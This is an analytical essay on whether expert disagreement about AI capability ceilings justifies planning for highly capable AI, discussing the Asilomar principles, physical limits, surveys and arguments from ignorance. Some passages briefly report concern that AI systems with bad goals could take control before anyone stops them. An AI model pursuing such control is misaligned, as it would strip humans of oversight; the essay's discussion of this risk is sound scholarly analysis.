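# Does expert disagreement about how capable AI can become justify planning for high capability?

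## The argument from "no consensus" and the terms it uses

In early 2017, researchers and industry leaders in artificial intelligence met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on 23 guidelines for their field. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, organised the meeting. Principle 19 of the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), titled "Capability Caution", reads: "There being no consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future ..."

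A capability ceiling is a level beyond which AI systems will not improve, whether the limit comes from physics, current methods, resources or the tasks themselves. The Asilomar attendees disagreed about ceilings but largely agreed on how to treat the question. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers polled attendees on competing wordings and kept only principles that at least 90% of them supported. About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have since signed the list, and a Californian resolution, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), repeats the sentence on ceilings word for word.

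In *How Smart Can AI Get?*, a commentary on the principle that the institute published a few weeks after the meeting, Conn (2017) wrote that until there is concrete evidence of what AI can achieve, it is "safer to assume that there are no upper limits" and to plan accordingly. This goes further than the principle. A driver who does not know whether the bridge ahead is open should not assume that it is closed, but that is no reason to assume that it is open. Similarly, a planner can decline to assume a ceiling (the weak reading of the principle) without planning as if AI will become very capable (the strong reading). Conn's commentary states the strong reading, but the sentence adopted at Asilomar supports only the weak one.

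Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the future of technology, wrote in *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness* that the principle, as the institute worded it, "goes both ways", so nobody should assume that the limits are extremely high either. The rest of the Asilomar list supports his reading because it covers planning in separate principles. Under principle 20, care and resources should be in proportion to the change that advanced AI could bring. Under principle 21, efforts against AI risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact". Nobody can work out an expected impact without some idea of how probable the impact is, which principle 19, the capability caution principle, does not provide.

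Conn also asked several researchers for their views. All of them opposed assuming upper limits, though their reasons would lead to rather different plans. Stefano Ermon of Stanford said that people a hundred years ago would have done badly at imagining the present. When prediction is that hard, he said, "it's better to play it safe." But the difficulty of prediction does not favour high forecasts over low ones, so Ermon's advice to play it "safe" depends on a judgement about which mistake would do more harm.

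Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville put that view openly. Cryptographers design for the worst case, and he thought that people working on AI safety should likewise assume that AI will become "maximally capable". If the assumption turned out wrong, "we will still be in great shape." Designing a cipher to resist an impossibly strong attacker takes little extra effort, but a mistaken worst-case assumption about AI might do more harm. Dan Weld of the University of Washington already had doubts in 2017, and in effect he accepted the weak reading and objected to the strong one. He agreed with the principle because, as a scientist, he opposed unjustified assumptions. But it bothered him because he thought it hinted that superhuman AI was close, and he feared that this would distract people from job losses and from terrorists who might misuse AI.

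Guruduth Banavar of IBM did not share the worry about distraction. He said that he did not want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be", because low expectations could deprive people of the benefits. His colleague Francesca Rossi saw no upper limit to what people and AI systems could do together. Both treated the principle as a reason to build ambitiously, unlike Yampolskiy.

### The argument in steps

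The no-consensus argument is the inference from "experts disagree about the ceiling" to "we should plan for high capability". People tend to make it in a sentence or two. Written out, it has five steps:

1. Experts disagree about whether AI will reach a capability ceiling, and where.
2. So nobody can rule out that AI will become highly capable.
3. So that possibility deserves real weight.
4. Failing to prepare for highly capable AI would cost far more than preparing for it needlessly.
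5. So we should prepare.

The opening premise is a claim about what experts believe, so surveys and published statements can support it. But it groups together different disagreements. An expert who expects today's methods to stall disagrees with the optimists about the limits of those methods, while one who thinks no machine could ever surpass a human mind disagrees with them about the limits of machines in general.

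Expert disagreement shows that nobody can rule out highly capable AI only if the disagreement reflects the state of the evidence. If half the experts disagreed because they had not read a sound proof that the other half had read, the question would still be settled. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, argues from the evidence instead. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he says that there is no scientific reason to think humans are at the peak of intelligence and that computers already beat people at many specialised tasks. He concludes that AI beyond human level "cannot be ruled out".

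The widest gap is between "cannot be ruled out" and "deserves real weight". Nobody can rule out that a tossed coin will land on its edge. A possibility that the evidence leaves open may have a chance of one in two or one in a billion, and a planner cannot work out which from disagreement alone. People who make the argument well therefore add other evidence. A contributor to *The basic argument for AI safety*, an online forum discussion, reasons that superintelligence is especially likely to arrive in decades when progress surprises almost everyone and a fair number of experts think that more of the same could soon lead there. Bengio likewise recalls that before ChatGPT most researchers, himself included, thought such abilities were decades away. In both cases the surprising progress is the evidence. The experts matter because some of them take the possibility seriously, which would count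 for something even if nobody disagreed with them.

Step 4 compares two losses. This requires forecasts of what would happen in each case and value judgements about how bad the results would be. The comparison also depends on what "preparing" covers, since a research grant and a ban on new models would involve very different losses. The conclusion then relies on an unstated decision rule, a principle that turns probabilities and losses into a choice.

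### Credence, expected loss and unknown probabilities

The most familiar decision rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. An option's expected loss is the total of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The probabilities are credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.3 in rain.

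Sandberg's example is a house fire. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down each year, so the expected loss is $300 a year. If alarms and an extinguisher would halve that loss, they save $150 a year on average and are worth buying at $50 a year, even though they will do nothing in nearly every year. An AI researcher interviewed by the Future of Life Institute about the Asilomar principle on risks used the same reasoning to argue that "a small probability of a very high consequence" is enough to make the subject serious.

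The calculation for the house is easy because the probability of a fire is roughly known. Insurers have counted the fires in many thousands of similar houses over many years. No such record exists for the ceiling on AI capability, and people disagree about what follows. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton hold that estimating the probability of risk from human-level AI is "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the passage to oppose it. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio proposes collecting experts' probability estimates, for instance through a poll, and averaging the expected loss over them.

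The blogger Scott Alexander argues more bluntly, in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, that someone with no information about a statement should give it 50%, and that anyone who prefers another figure should provide an argument for it. But this rule gives different answers depending on how the possible outcomes are divided. A person with no information would give AI a one-half chance of passing the human level if the options were passing it or not, but seems bound to say one third if the options were stopping below that level, stopping at it or passing it. Alexander is aware of this problem, and in the same essay he mocks the idea of listing a hundred possible outcomes and giving each of them 1%.

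### The same premise with the opposite conclusion

People also often cite a lack of consensus as a reason for holding back. In September 2024, during a dispute over a Californian bill on the safety of the largest AI models, seventeen academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They observed that the field "lacks consensus on the evidence base", including on whether and when various risks will materialise, and concluded that the evidence for the risk should meet a high standard before lawmakers adopt "highly committal policy". But they also asked for early-warning tests and for a blueprint that pairs possible developments with policy responses, so that people who disagree about the future can still agree on what to do in each case.

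Casper and colleagues answer that too high a standard of evidence makes evidence harder to get, since transparency rules are one way of getting it. They also point out that the physicist Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that the science of climate change was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time", and that tobacco's defenders had argued in much the same way in the 1960s. These precedents show that a call for consensus can be a delaying tactic, but not that it always is. Ajeya Cotra, who is very worried about AI, gives the best account of why a decent society might insist on consensus. In *Science and speculation* (2026) she compares science to a court that throws out hearsay. Strict rules of evidence make both institutions slow. Svante Arrhenius, for example, estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, some eighty years before there was anything like a consensus. Yet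 she expects that if policymakers loosened those rules, the result would more likely be vaccine bans than thoughtful AI law. She fears that AI moves too fast for such strict rules, but she still thinks researchers have a chance of building enough agreement in time.

The economist Tyler Cowen went further than asking for delay. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argued that nobody can foresee the results of so large a change, that "radical agnosticism" is therefore the right attitude, and that "we should take the plunge." Alexander took this as a plain fallacy, which infers that things will be fine from the fact that we have no idea what will happen. By that logic, he wrote, people could relax about a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. The criticism is fair to the part of Cowen's essay where he seems to treat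 the lack of a forecast as making the danger smaller. But Cowen also argues that the calm of recent decades is ending with or without AI, that the benefits of AI could be immense, and that a pause would give China the lead. These claims about harms and benefits play the same role as step 4 in the no-consensus argument, but they support the opposite conclusion.

Disagreement does not determine what to do in the meantime, so each side adds a view about who should bear the burden of proof. Sandberg would put it on whichever side's belief would be dangerous if wrong, while Bommasani and colleagues put it on whoever proposes a costly and binding law.

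*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a web supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that disagreement among experts does not establish the book's thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the disagreement as a sign that the field is immature. They add that immature fields are usually safe, since physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter could not have built an atomic bomb. But AI developers can produce powerful systems without understanding how they work. This argument uses the premise more carefully than most, though it bears on how well people understand AI and hardly at all on how capable AI will become.

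### Believing, assuming, preparing and restricting

"Planning for high capability" covers at least four things, and a person can do some of them without the others.

Believing that AI will become very capable means having a high credence that it will. Only evidence about what will happen is relevant to that credence. A powerful AI would be dangerous, but that is no reason to think it more likely.

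Assuming it means taking it as given within a particular piece of planning. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argued that people act on such assumptions as well as on their beliefs, and that they can reasonably accept a proposition for one purpose and not for another. An engineer may design a bridge to hold a solid line of loaded lorries without expecting to see one there. Sandberg similarly advises planners to assume that an AI is very capable when they ask what could go wrong, but to assume that such cleverness is hard to achieve when a safety scheme depends on one clever system watching over another. A planner can use both assumptions in one plan without contradiction, because neither is a belief.

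Preparing means spending money now, for example on safety research or on staff who can test new models, so that things go less badly if AI does become very capable. It does not require believing that outcome is likely, just as buying a smoke alarm does not require expecting a fire. Bengio's advice to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony that openparliament.ca reproduces, was mostly of this kind. He said that researchers disagree about the scenarios, so governments should invest in better understanding what may be coming and make sure to avoid the catastrophic cases.

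Restricting means stopping or limiting what developers may build. The Future of Life Institute has moved in this direction since Asilomar. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, along with strong public support. This consensus is about safety, whereas the one found lacking in 2017 was about how capable AI could become. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, argues from unresolved debates to a pause in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He puts the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at about 50%, a figure he does not claim is precise but uses to convey that the most basic debates about AI's future and safety are still open. He wants a pause now because he expects those debates to stay open until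 it is too late to change course.

Whatever one makes of the 50% figure, a pause needs a stronger justification than a smoke alarm does. It delays benefits that some people would then miss, and it protects everyone only if rival developers and countries comply. Cowen, for one, thought no international agreement could secure that. None of the five steps of the no-consensus argument helps establish whether rivals would comply.

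## What experts disagree about when they disagree about ceilings

The experts who disagree in the first step of the no-consensus argument do not all mean the same thing by a ceiling. A physicist may mean the limit that the laws of nature place on every computer, which makes no difference to anyone's plans for this century. An engineer who thinks that chatbots will soon run out of text to learn from is describing a limit that could change next year's budget.

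### The laws of physics

Nobody disputes that physics limits what computers can do. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how far away that limit is by considering the most powerful computer that could be made from one kilogram of matter in one litre of space, roughly the size of a laptop.

Each logical operation moves some part of a computer from one distinguishable state to another. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to make such a change, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. So a computer with energy E can do at most 2E/πħ operations a second, and dividing the energy among many processors does not raise the total. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram of matter has about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy, so a one-kilogram computer can do at most about 5.4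 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Computers in 2000 performed about 10¹⁰ operations per second, 40 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) fewer than Lloyd's laptop would. At the pace of Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every two years, closing that gap would take 250 years, according to the end of Lloyd's article, as quoted in an email by John Clark (2000). Lloyd thought the pace was highly unlikely to last, and he did not promise that anyone could ever build the machine. Almost all the energy in an ordinary laptop is locked up in the mass of its particles, whereas Lloyd's would use all of its energy for computing.

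*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers less exotic machines. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. At ten erasures per arithmetic operation, chips could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They now do about 10¹³, so they could become about three million times more efficient. The note estimates a further gain of about five orders of magnitude from making more chips and running them on solar power collected on Earth, and about twelve from better software.

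The software figure is the largest of these and the least certain. It starts from a guess that training a future model as capable as a person would take 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in learning up to adulthood. It then adds another four to ten orders of magnitude because brains are also far from ideal learners.

More computation also does not always produce much more capability. A codebreaker who tries every possible key must do twice the work for each extra bit in the key, so a computer 10⁴⁰ times faster could crack keys only about 133 bits longer in the same time. Nobody knows how many important problems are like this. The physical limits leave enormous room for computation, but we cannot infer from them how clever a machine could become with it.

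### The limits of current methods

Most experts who expect a ceiling have a much nearer one in mind. Today's chatbots grew out of large language models, networks trained to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes them in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* and explains why they might be right. She argues that people learn by acting on the world and seeking out information, while a language model passively predicts text.

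Mitchell's main evidence is how uneven the models' abilities are. Researchers at Apple took simple arithmetic problems and added irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. Their size doesn't change the answer, which is 190, but all the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals. She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said these models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental.

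This is good evidence that we can infer little about a model's other abilities from a high score on one test. It is weaker evidence about ceilings, because a system can get a question about kiwis wrong and still beat people at advanced mathematics. LeCun and Browning were writing about systems trained on language alone. As Mitchell explains, developers now add a lot of further training, for example on human ratings of the models' answers.

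In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider two more doubts about current methods: that making language models bigger cannot give them the ability to plan, and that models will learn badly from text written by other models once human text runs out. They reply that such doubts may apply more to the next few decades than to the next few thousand years, since researchers can replace a method that stalls. That is fair on their timescale, but for a ministry with a ten-year plan, a twenty-year stall is in practice the same as a ceiling.

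Cappelen and colleagues consider the long run because they are asking how humanity might survive AI. One of their four answers is a "technical plateau", in which scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. (The others are a worldwide ban, AI systems whose goals lead them to spare us, and reliable ways to detect and disable systems whose goals don't.) To protect us, the plateau would have to be surprisingly low. Millions of AI systems no smarter than people could threaten humanity if they ran much of the economy and controlled its weapons, and terrorists might not need a superhuman system either. So even a proof that AI could never surpass the best human experts would not by itself show that we are safe.

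### Data, money and energy

AI developers have improved their systems partly by spending more on them, but they cannot keep raising their spending at the same rate forever. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), estimate that the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before electrical power and other constraints stop them, probably within a decade. Even with enough power, developers could run short of chips or data. Better algorithms would add a factor of about 1,000 over the same period, but combined growth would still slow from at least tenfold a year to about fivefold.

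MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless expect AI to go far beyond human level, partly because AI systems could take over the research that improves them. Better software would produce better AI researchers, who would write better software, without needing new power stations. This feedback loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold improvement, the process soon fizzles out. Based on past gains in several kinds of software, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of accelerating progress at only roughly even, though they think AI could get far beyond human level without the feedback loop.

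*But won't we run out of data*, another web supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that a human being runs on about 100 watts, as much as a large light bulb. If evolution could produce human intelligence on so little power, then today's data centres use so much because of how they are designed, not because intelligence requires it. The supplement also argues that AI is now safe from the "AI winters" of the past, when public funders lost interest, because private investors and paying customers support it. But private investors can lose interest too, and the supplement concedes that AI techniques may yet hit "some sort of wall".

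### A ceiling at human level

The human ceiling is the claim that AI will stop improving at about the level of the best human experts. Hardly anyone defends it for every task, but Narayanan and Kapoor defend it for some tasks in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that both tasks involve a great deal of "irreducible error", which comes from chance in the events themselves, and that people are already close to the limit.

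No amount of intelligence is enough for some tasks, such as predicting a chaotic system far ahead. Suppose that small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would then extend the forecast by only about twenty days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. A much more intelligent forecaster would soon reach the same limit.

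The AI Futures Project, which forecasts very fast progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that some error is irreducible but that its members "see no reason to place this at the human level". The best forecaster in a village will usually lose to the best in a city, who will lose to the best in the world, and all of them improve with better tools. Someone writing in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the limit. Since then the psychologist Philip Tetlock has identified "superforecasters" who beat them, and forecasting platforms have found ways to combine many people's predictions that beat single forecasters. The group compares assuming that the current champion cannot be beaten to seeing that the fastest runner reaches 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

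This argument seems to me decisive against a general human ceiling, which Google DeepMind also rejects in its safety planning. There is no reason to expect evolution to have stopped exactly where forecasting becomes impossible to improve. But the argument does not show how much room for improvement is left in any particular task, and the AI Futures Project admits that there may not be much in forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction at least has the merit that a forecasting tournament could refute it.

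### Slow experiments

AI progress on some tasks is slow because it depends on experience in the real world. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took over two decades, because a car that learns from its mistakes on a real road may kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug trials to economic policy.

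The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours, so the delay in self-driving cars came from how much data the AI needed, and that amount could fall. This is a good answer for driving but a poor one for drugs, because researchers who want to know whether patients are alive five years after a treatment have to wait five years.

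MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments will slow progress, but reply that mathematics and computer science could advance quickly in the meantime, and that AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most useful experiments. In their main model, this is enough to produce a century of technological progress in a decade. But in a footnote, they try a more pessimistic model, in which additional researchers eventually have little to do except wait for results. Multiplying research effort by ten million then speeds up technology only about thirteenfold. This still just meets their target, but they admit that the case "no longer seems clear", especially since this model leaves out the tendency of ideas to become harder to find.

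People who agree about how capable AI will become can still disagree about what it will change. Writers at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, find it quite plausible that AI would far surpass human experts once it had automated AI research. They are much less sure that many such systems could produce science-fiction technologies within a couple of years, as some people expect.

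### Whether "superintelligence" makes sense

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the usual way of asking the question, which places mice, humans and machines far beyond us on a single line of intelligence. They argue that intelligence is not one quantity and that nobody can measure it across species. They focus instead on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, which people get mostly from technology. Modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors but would seem "superintelligent" to them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI.

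The AI Futures Project borrows its answer from *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* (Garfinkel and colleagues, 2017), a spoof paper that uses the same kind of argument to conclude that no machine could be larger than a human. Whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person depends on whether we compare length, weight or volume, but a jumbo jet is larger by any reasonable measure. Similarly, it may be pointless to ask whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

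The reply answers the charge of incoherence. A vague word can have clear cases, and anyone who dislikes "superintelligence" can list the tasks at which a system beats every human expert. But the reply does not address Narayanan and Kapoor's other point, that AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. In chess, even that comparison no longer gives humans an advantage because, as they say, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, while critics expect that many will be.

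This dispute is about whether increasing capability must lead to AI systems that people cannot control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it must, though they accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely.

### What the surveys asked

In most surveys on the future of AI, respondents estimate when it will reach some level, which tells us little about whether it will stop there. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence came closer to asking about a ceiling in a survey for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. 76% of respondents said scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. According to The Decoder, the survey had 475 participants, 67% of them academics and 53% in North America.

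AAAI (2025) reports that respondents chose which themes to answer questions about, and that only 31% chose the one on AI with a physical body. The 76% may therefore be a share of far fewer than 475 people. Respondents were also judging current methods rather than machines in general, so a researcher could belong to the 76% and still agree with the chapter on AI with a physical body that there "seem to be no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level performance or beyond.

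A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues when AI would reach certain milestones. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could fully automate every occupation by 2116. A machine that is better at every task ought to be able to do every job, so much of the gap of almost seventy years must come from how the questions were worded. Neither question covered what would happen after machines had overtaken people.

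The newest figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

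The remaining 20% includes the chance of wars, bans, high costs and a panel that cannot agree on whether AGI has arrived, so it doesn't measure the chance of a ceiling alone. The dates also don't show how far AI would advance afterwards. Experts in the same survey came a little closer to that question when they estimated how important AI will be by 2040. They gave an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans, and 24% that it would rank with agriculture. But these estimates are about AI's effect on society, which could be enormous even if AI were not much cleverer than we are.

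In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it, and had them debate it and look for the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither side changed its views much. At the end the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%.

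The sceptics, like the concerned group, expected AI's ceiling to be high. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median for the concerned group was 88%. The two groups disagreed mainly about what would follow. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and people to respond to problems as they arose, while the concerned group thought that AI systems with bad goals could take control before anyone stopped them. The participants were few and were chosen for their differences, so the result cannot be generalised to all experts, but it shows that people can disagree widely about risk while almost agreeing about capability.

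A later pilot survey suggests that better measurements of AI alone will not end such disputes. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, worked with the institute to ask 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow from various hypothetical advances (METR, 2025). METR ran the survey because people were drawing very different conclusions from the same kind of evidence. Some of these people thought automating AI research would transform the economy, while others doubted the effects would be so dramatic.

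### The evidence from recent progress

Recent progress has made low ceilings harder to defend, at least for tasks with checkable answers. METR measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, by early 2025 the longest machine-learning tasks that the best models could generally complete had been doubling in length about every seven months. The best models also matched human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning optimisation problems, with time limits of about four hours or less. GPT-4 had done little better than guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions, but 18 months later newer models outscored the experts.

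Even forecasters who follow the field closely have had trouble keeping up. In the spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a stricter measure, which requires a model to succeed 80% of the time. The median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

Mitchell reports that AI systems have also earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. The medals show that AI can match very gifted young competitors. The long-standing problems are more relevant to a human ceiling, because nobody had solved them before. But people and AI worked on them together, the combination that Narayanan and Kapoor take as their standard, so these successes do not show what either could have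 done alone.

AI's ability to do research without a clear right answer is harder to test. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even a demanding test such as RE-Bench consists of self-contained problems with quick feedback, whereas real researchers have to choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble the work professionals do. Their example is GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. The exam rewards remembered knowledge, which language models are good at, so a high score is weak evidence that a model could practise law.

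High scores on short, well-defined tasks fit both views. Someone who expects a ceiling can say that AI excels where a computer can check its work, since developers can then train it on millions of graded attempts, and that no similar check exists for judging which research idea is worth a year's effort. Someone who expects no ceiling can answer that models were also poor at long programming tasks not long ago. Tests of open-ended research, on questions whose answers no model has seen, would help show which view is right, but would not settle how far beyond people AI could go once it had caught up.

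## Whether "no one has shown a limit" is an argument from ignorance

Nobody has shown that AI must stop improving at any level low enough to matter to a planner. People often conclude from this that there may be no such level, and some go on to say that we should expect none. That second claim looks like an argument from ignorance, a name that goes back to John Locke. The mistake is to conclude that a claim is true because nobody has shown it false, or false because nobody has shown it true.

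Arguments from ignorance are flawed because they support opposite conclusions equally well. *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002), a conference paper, opens with two examples, one concluding that God exists because nobody has ever proved that he does not, and the other concluding that God does not exist because nobody has ever proved that he does. The same reasoning would let us conclude that AI will go beyond the human level because nobody has shown that it will stop near there, or that it will stop near there because nobody has shown that it will go further.

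### From "possible" to "expect it"

The philosopher Jonathan Adler (1997), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, attributes much of the problem to the word "possible". He recalls the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a lone juror holds out against a murder conviction and asks the others to suppose that they are wrong. Another juror replies that the building might fall on his head, and that you can suppose anything. Adler agrees with the second juror. It is a bare possibility that the building will collapse, since this doesn't contradict anything the jurors have observed. A serious possibility is one that a sensible person does not disbelieve and treats as a live hypothesis. When no one has disproved a claim, people tend to take it as a serious possibility, though the lack of disproof shows only that it is a bare one.

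Adler's explanation is that we expect speakers to tell us something particular to their subject. If someone says that nobody has shown a limit to AI, we assume that this sets AI apart. But nobody has shown a limit to how comfortable chairs can become either, and no government treats that as a reason to make plans.

AI is a better candidate than chairs because of its recent progress and the lack of any good argument for a general ceiling at human level. This evidence makes highly capable AI a serious possibility, which is a reason to keep an open mind but not a reason to believe that it will happen. Adler borrows an ancient test of trying to believe that the number of stars is even. Nobody can show that it isn't, yet anyone who thinks about it will find that they can only suspend judgement.

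### When a failed search is evidence

People nevertheless often draw sensible conclusions from missing evidence. If a train's timetable does not list Hatfield, a passenger can conclude that the train does not stop there. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, gives the example of a thorough FBI investigation that finds no evidence that Bob is a Soviet spy. The investigators may reasonably conclude, at least for now, that he isn't one. They could conclude very little if they had only telephoned his landlord.

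The timetable and the investigation both rely on a premise that people usually leave unstated. As Hinton (2018) puts it in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, if the claim were true, we could reasonably expect reliable evidence of it to be available. Judging such an argument mostly means judging that premise.

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, express the same idea in probabilities, using the example of a drug that may be toxic. As an illustration, suppose the drug has a 50% chance of being toxic, and a laboratory test detects 70% of toxic drugs and gives a false alarm for 5% of safe ones. If the test finds nothing, Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, puts the chance that the drug is safe at 76%. If the test detected only 10% of toxic drugs, the same result would put that chance at just 51%. Finding nothing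 is therefore stronger evidence of safety when the test was more likely to detect toxicity.

On this account, "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a bad argument because of what we know about ghosts and our ways of detecting them. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, call such textbook examples weak rather than unsound. Other arguments of the same form can be strong. Hahn and colleagues imagine asking the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming and hearing that "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming". You learn almost nothing from this if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everybody has replied, you can conclude that Smith is coming.

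In an experiment, 72 undergraduates made roughly this distinction. On average, they rated arguments of the ghost form 3.36 out of 10 for how convincing they were, but gave 6.16 to arguments that used a library's catalogue to judge whether a book was on its shelves. Persuasive arguments aren't always sound, but the students seem to have been right here.

The statement "no one has shown a limit to AI" leaves open how many people have tried to show one. The World Health Organization used similar wording in April 2020, when it stated that there was no evidence that people who had recovered from COVID-19 and had antibodies were protected from a second infection. As *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* points out, this could mean that scientists had looked for immunity and failed to find it, or that they had not looked yet. Only a failed search would have been a reason to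 doubt that people became immune.

### Google DeepMind's search

The clearest attempt to look for a limit to AI is in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Shah, Irpan and colleagues assume that human ability is not a ceiling for AI on any task. After two claims about what AI systems have already achieved, they say they know of "no principled arguments" for why AI would stop at the level of the best humans. Their main evidence for this last claim, which they call "somewhat anecdotal", is that they have searched for such arguments "unsuccessfully". They acknowledge that arguments they don't know of may exist.

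How much should this search lower our credence in a human ceiling? Let h be the credence before the search and s the chance that the search would succeed if there were a ceiling. Assume for the moment that every ceiling comes with a sound argument for it, and that the searchers would never mistake a bad argument for a sound one. Then

credence after a failed search = h(1 − s) / [h(1 − s) + (1 − h)].

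Suppose, for illustration, that h is 0.30. If the search had a 20% chance of finding an existing argument, its failure lowers the credence to 0.24/0.94, or about 0.26. With an 80% chance, the credence falls to 0.06/0.76, or about 0.08. The first search should hardly change anyone's plans, while the second would justify treating a human ceiling as unlikely.

It's hard to say which of these is closer to DeepMind's search. The paper has thirty authors who know the field well, and a convincing proof that machines cannot surpass people would be so famous that they could hardly miss it. This suggests a high value of s for simple, general arguments. But the paper describes the search in a single sentence, without explaining where they looked or what would count as "principled". Narayanan and Kapoor also published their argument for a human ceiling in forecasting and persuasion in 2025. Their argument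 is weak, but it is of the right kind, since DeepMind's assumption covers tasks one by one. So the search that found nothing in early 2025 did not cover every argument people could think of.

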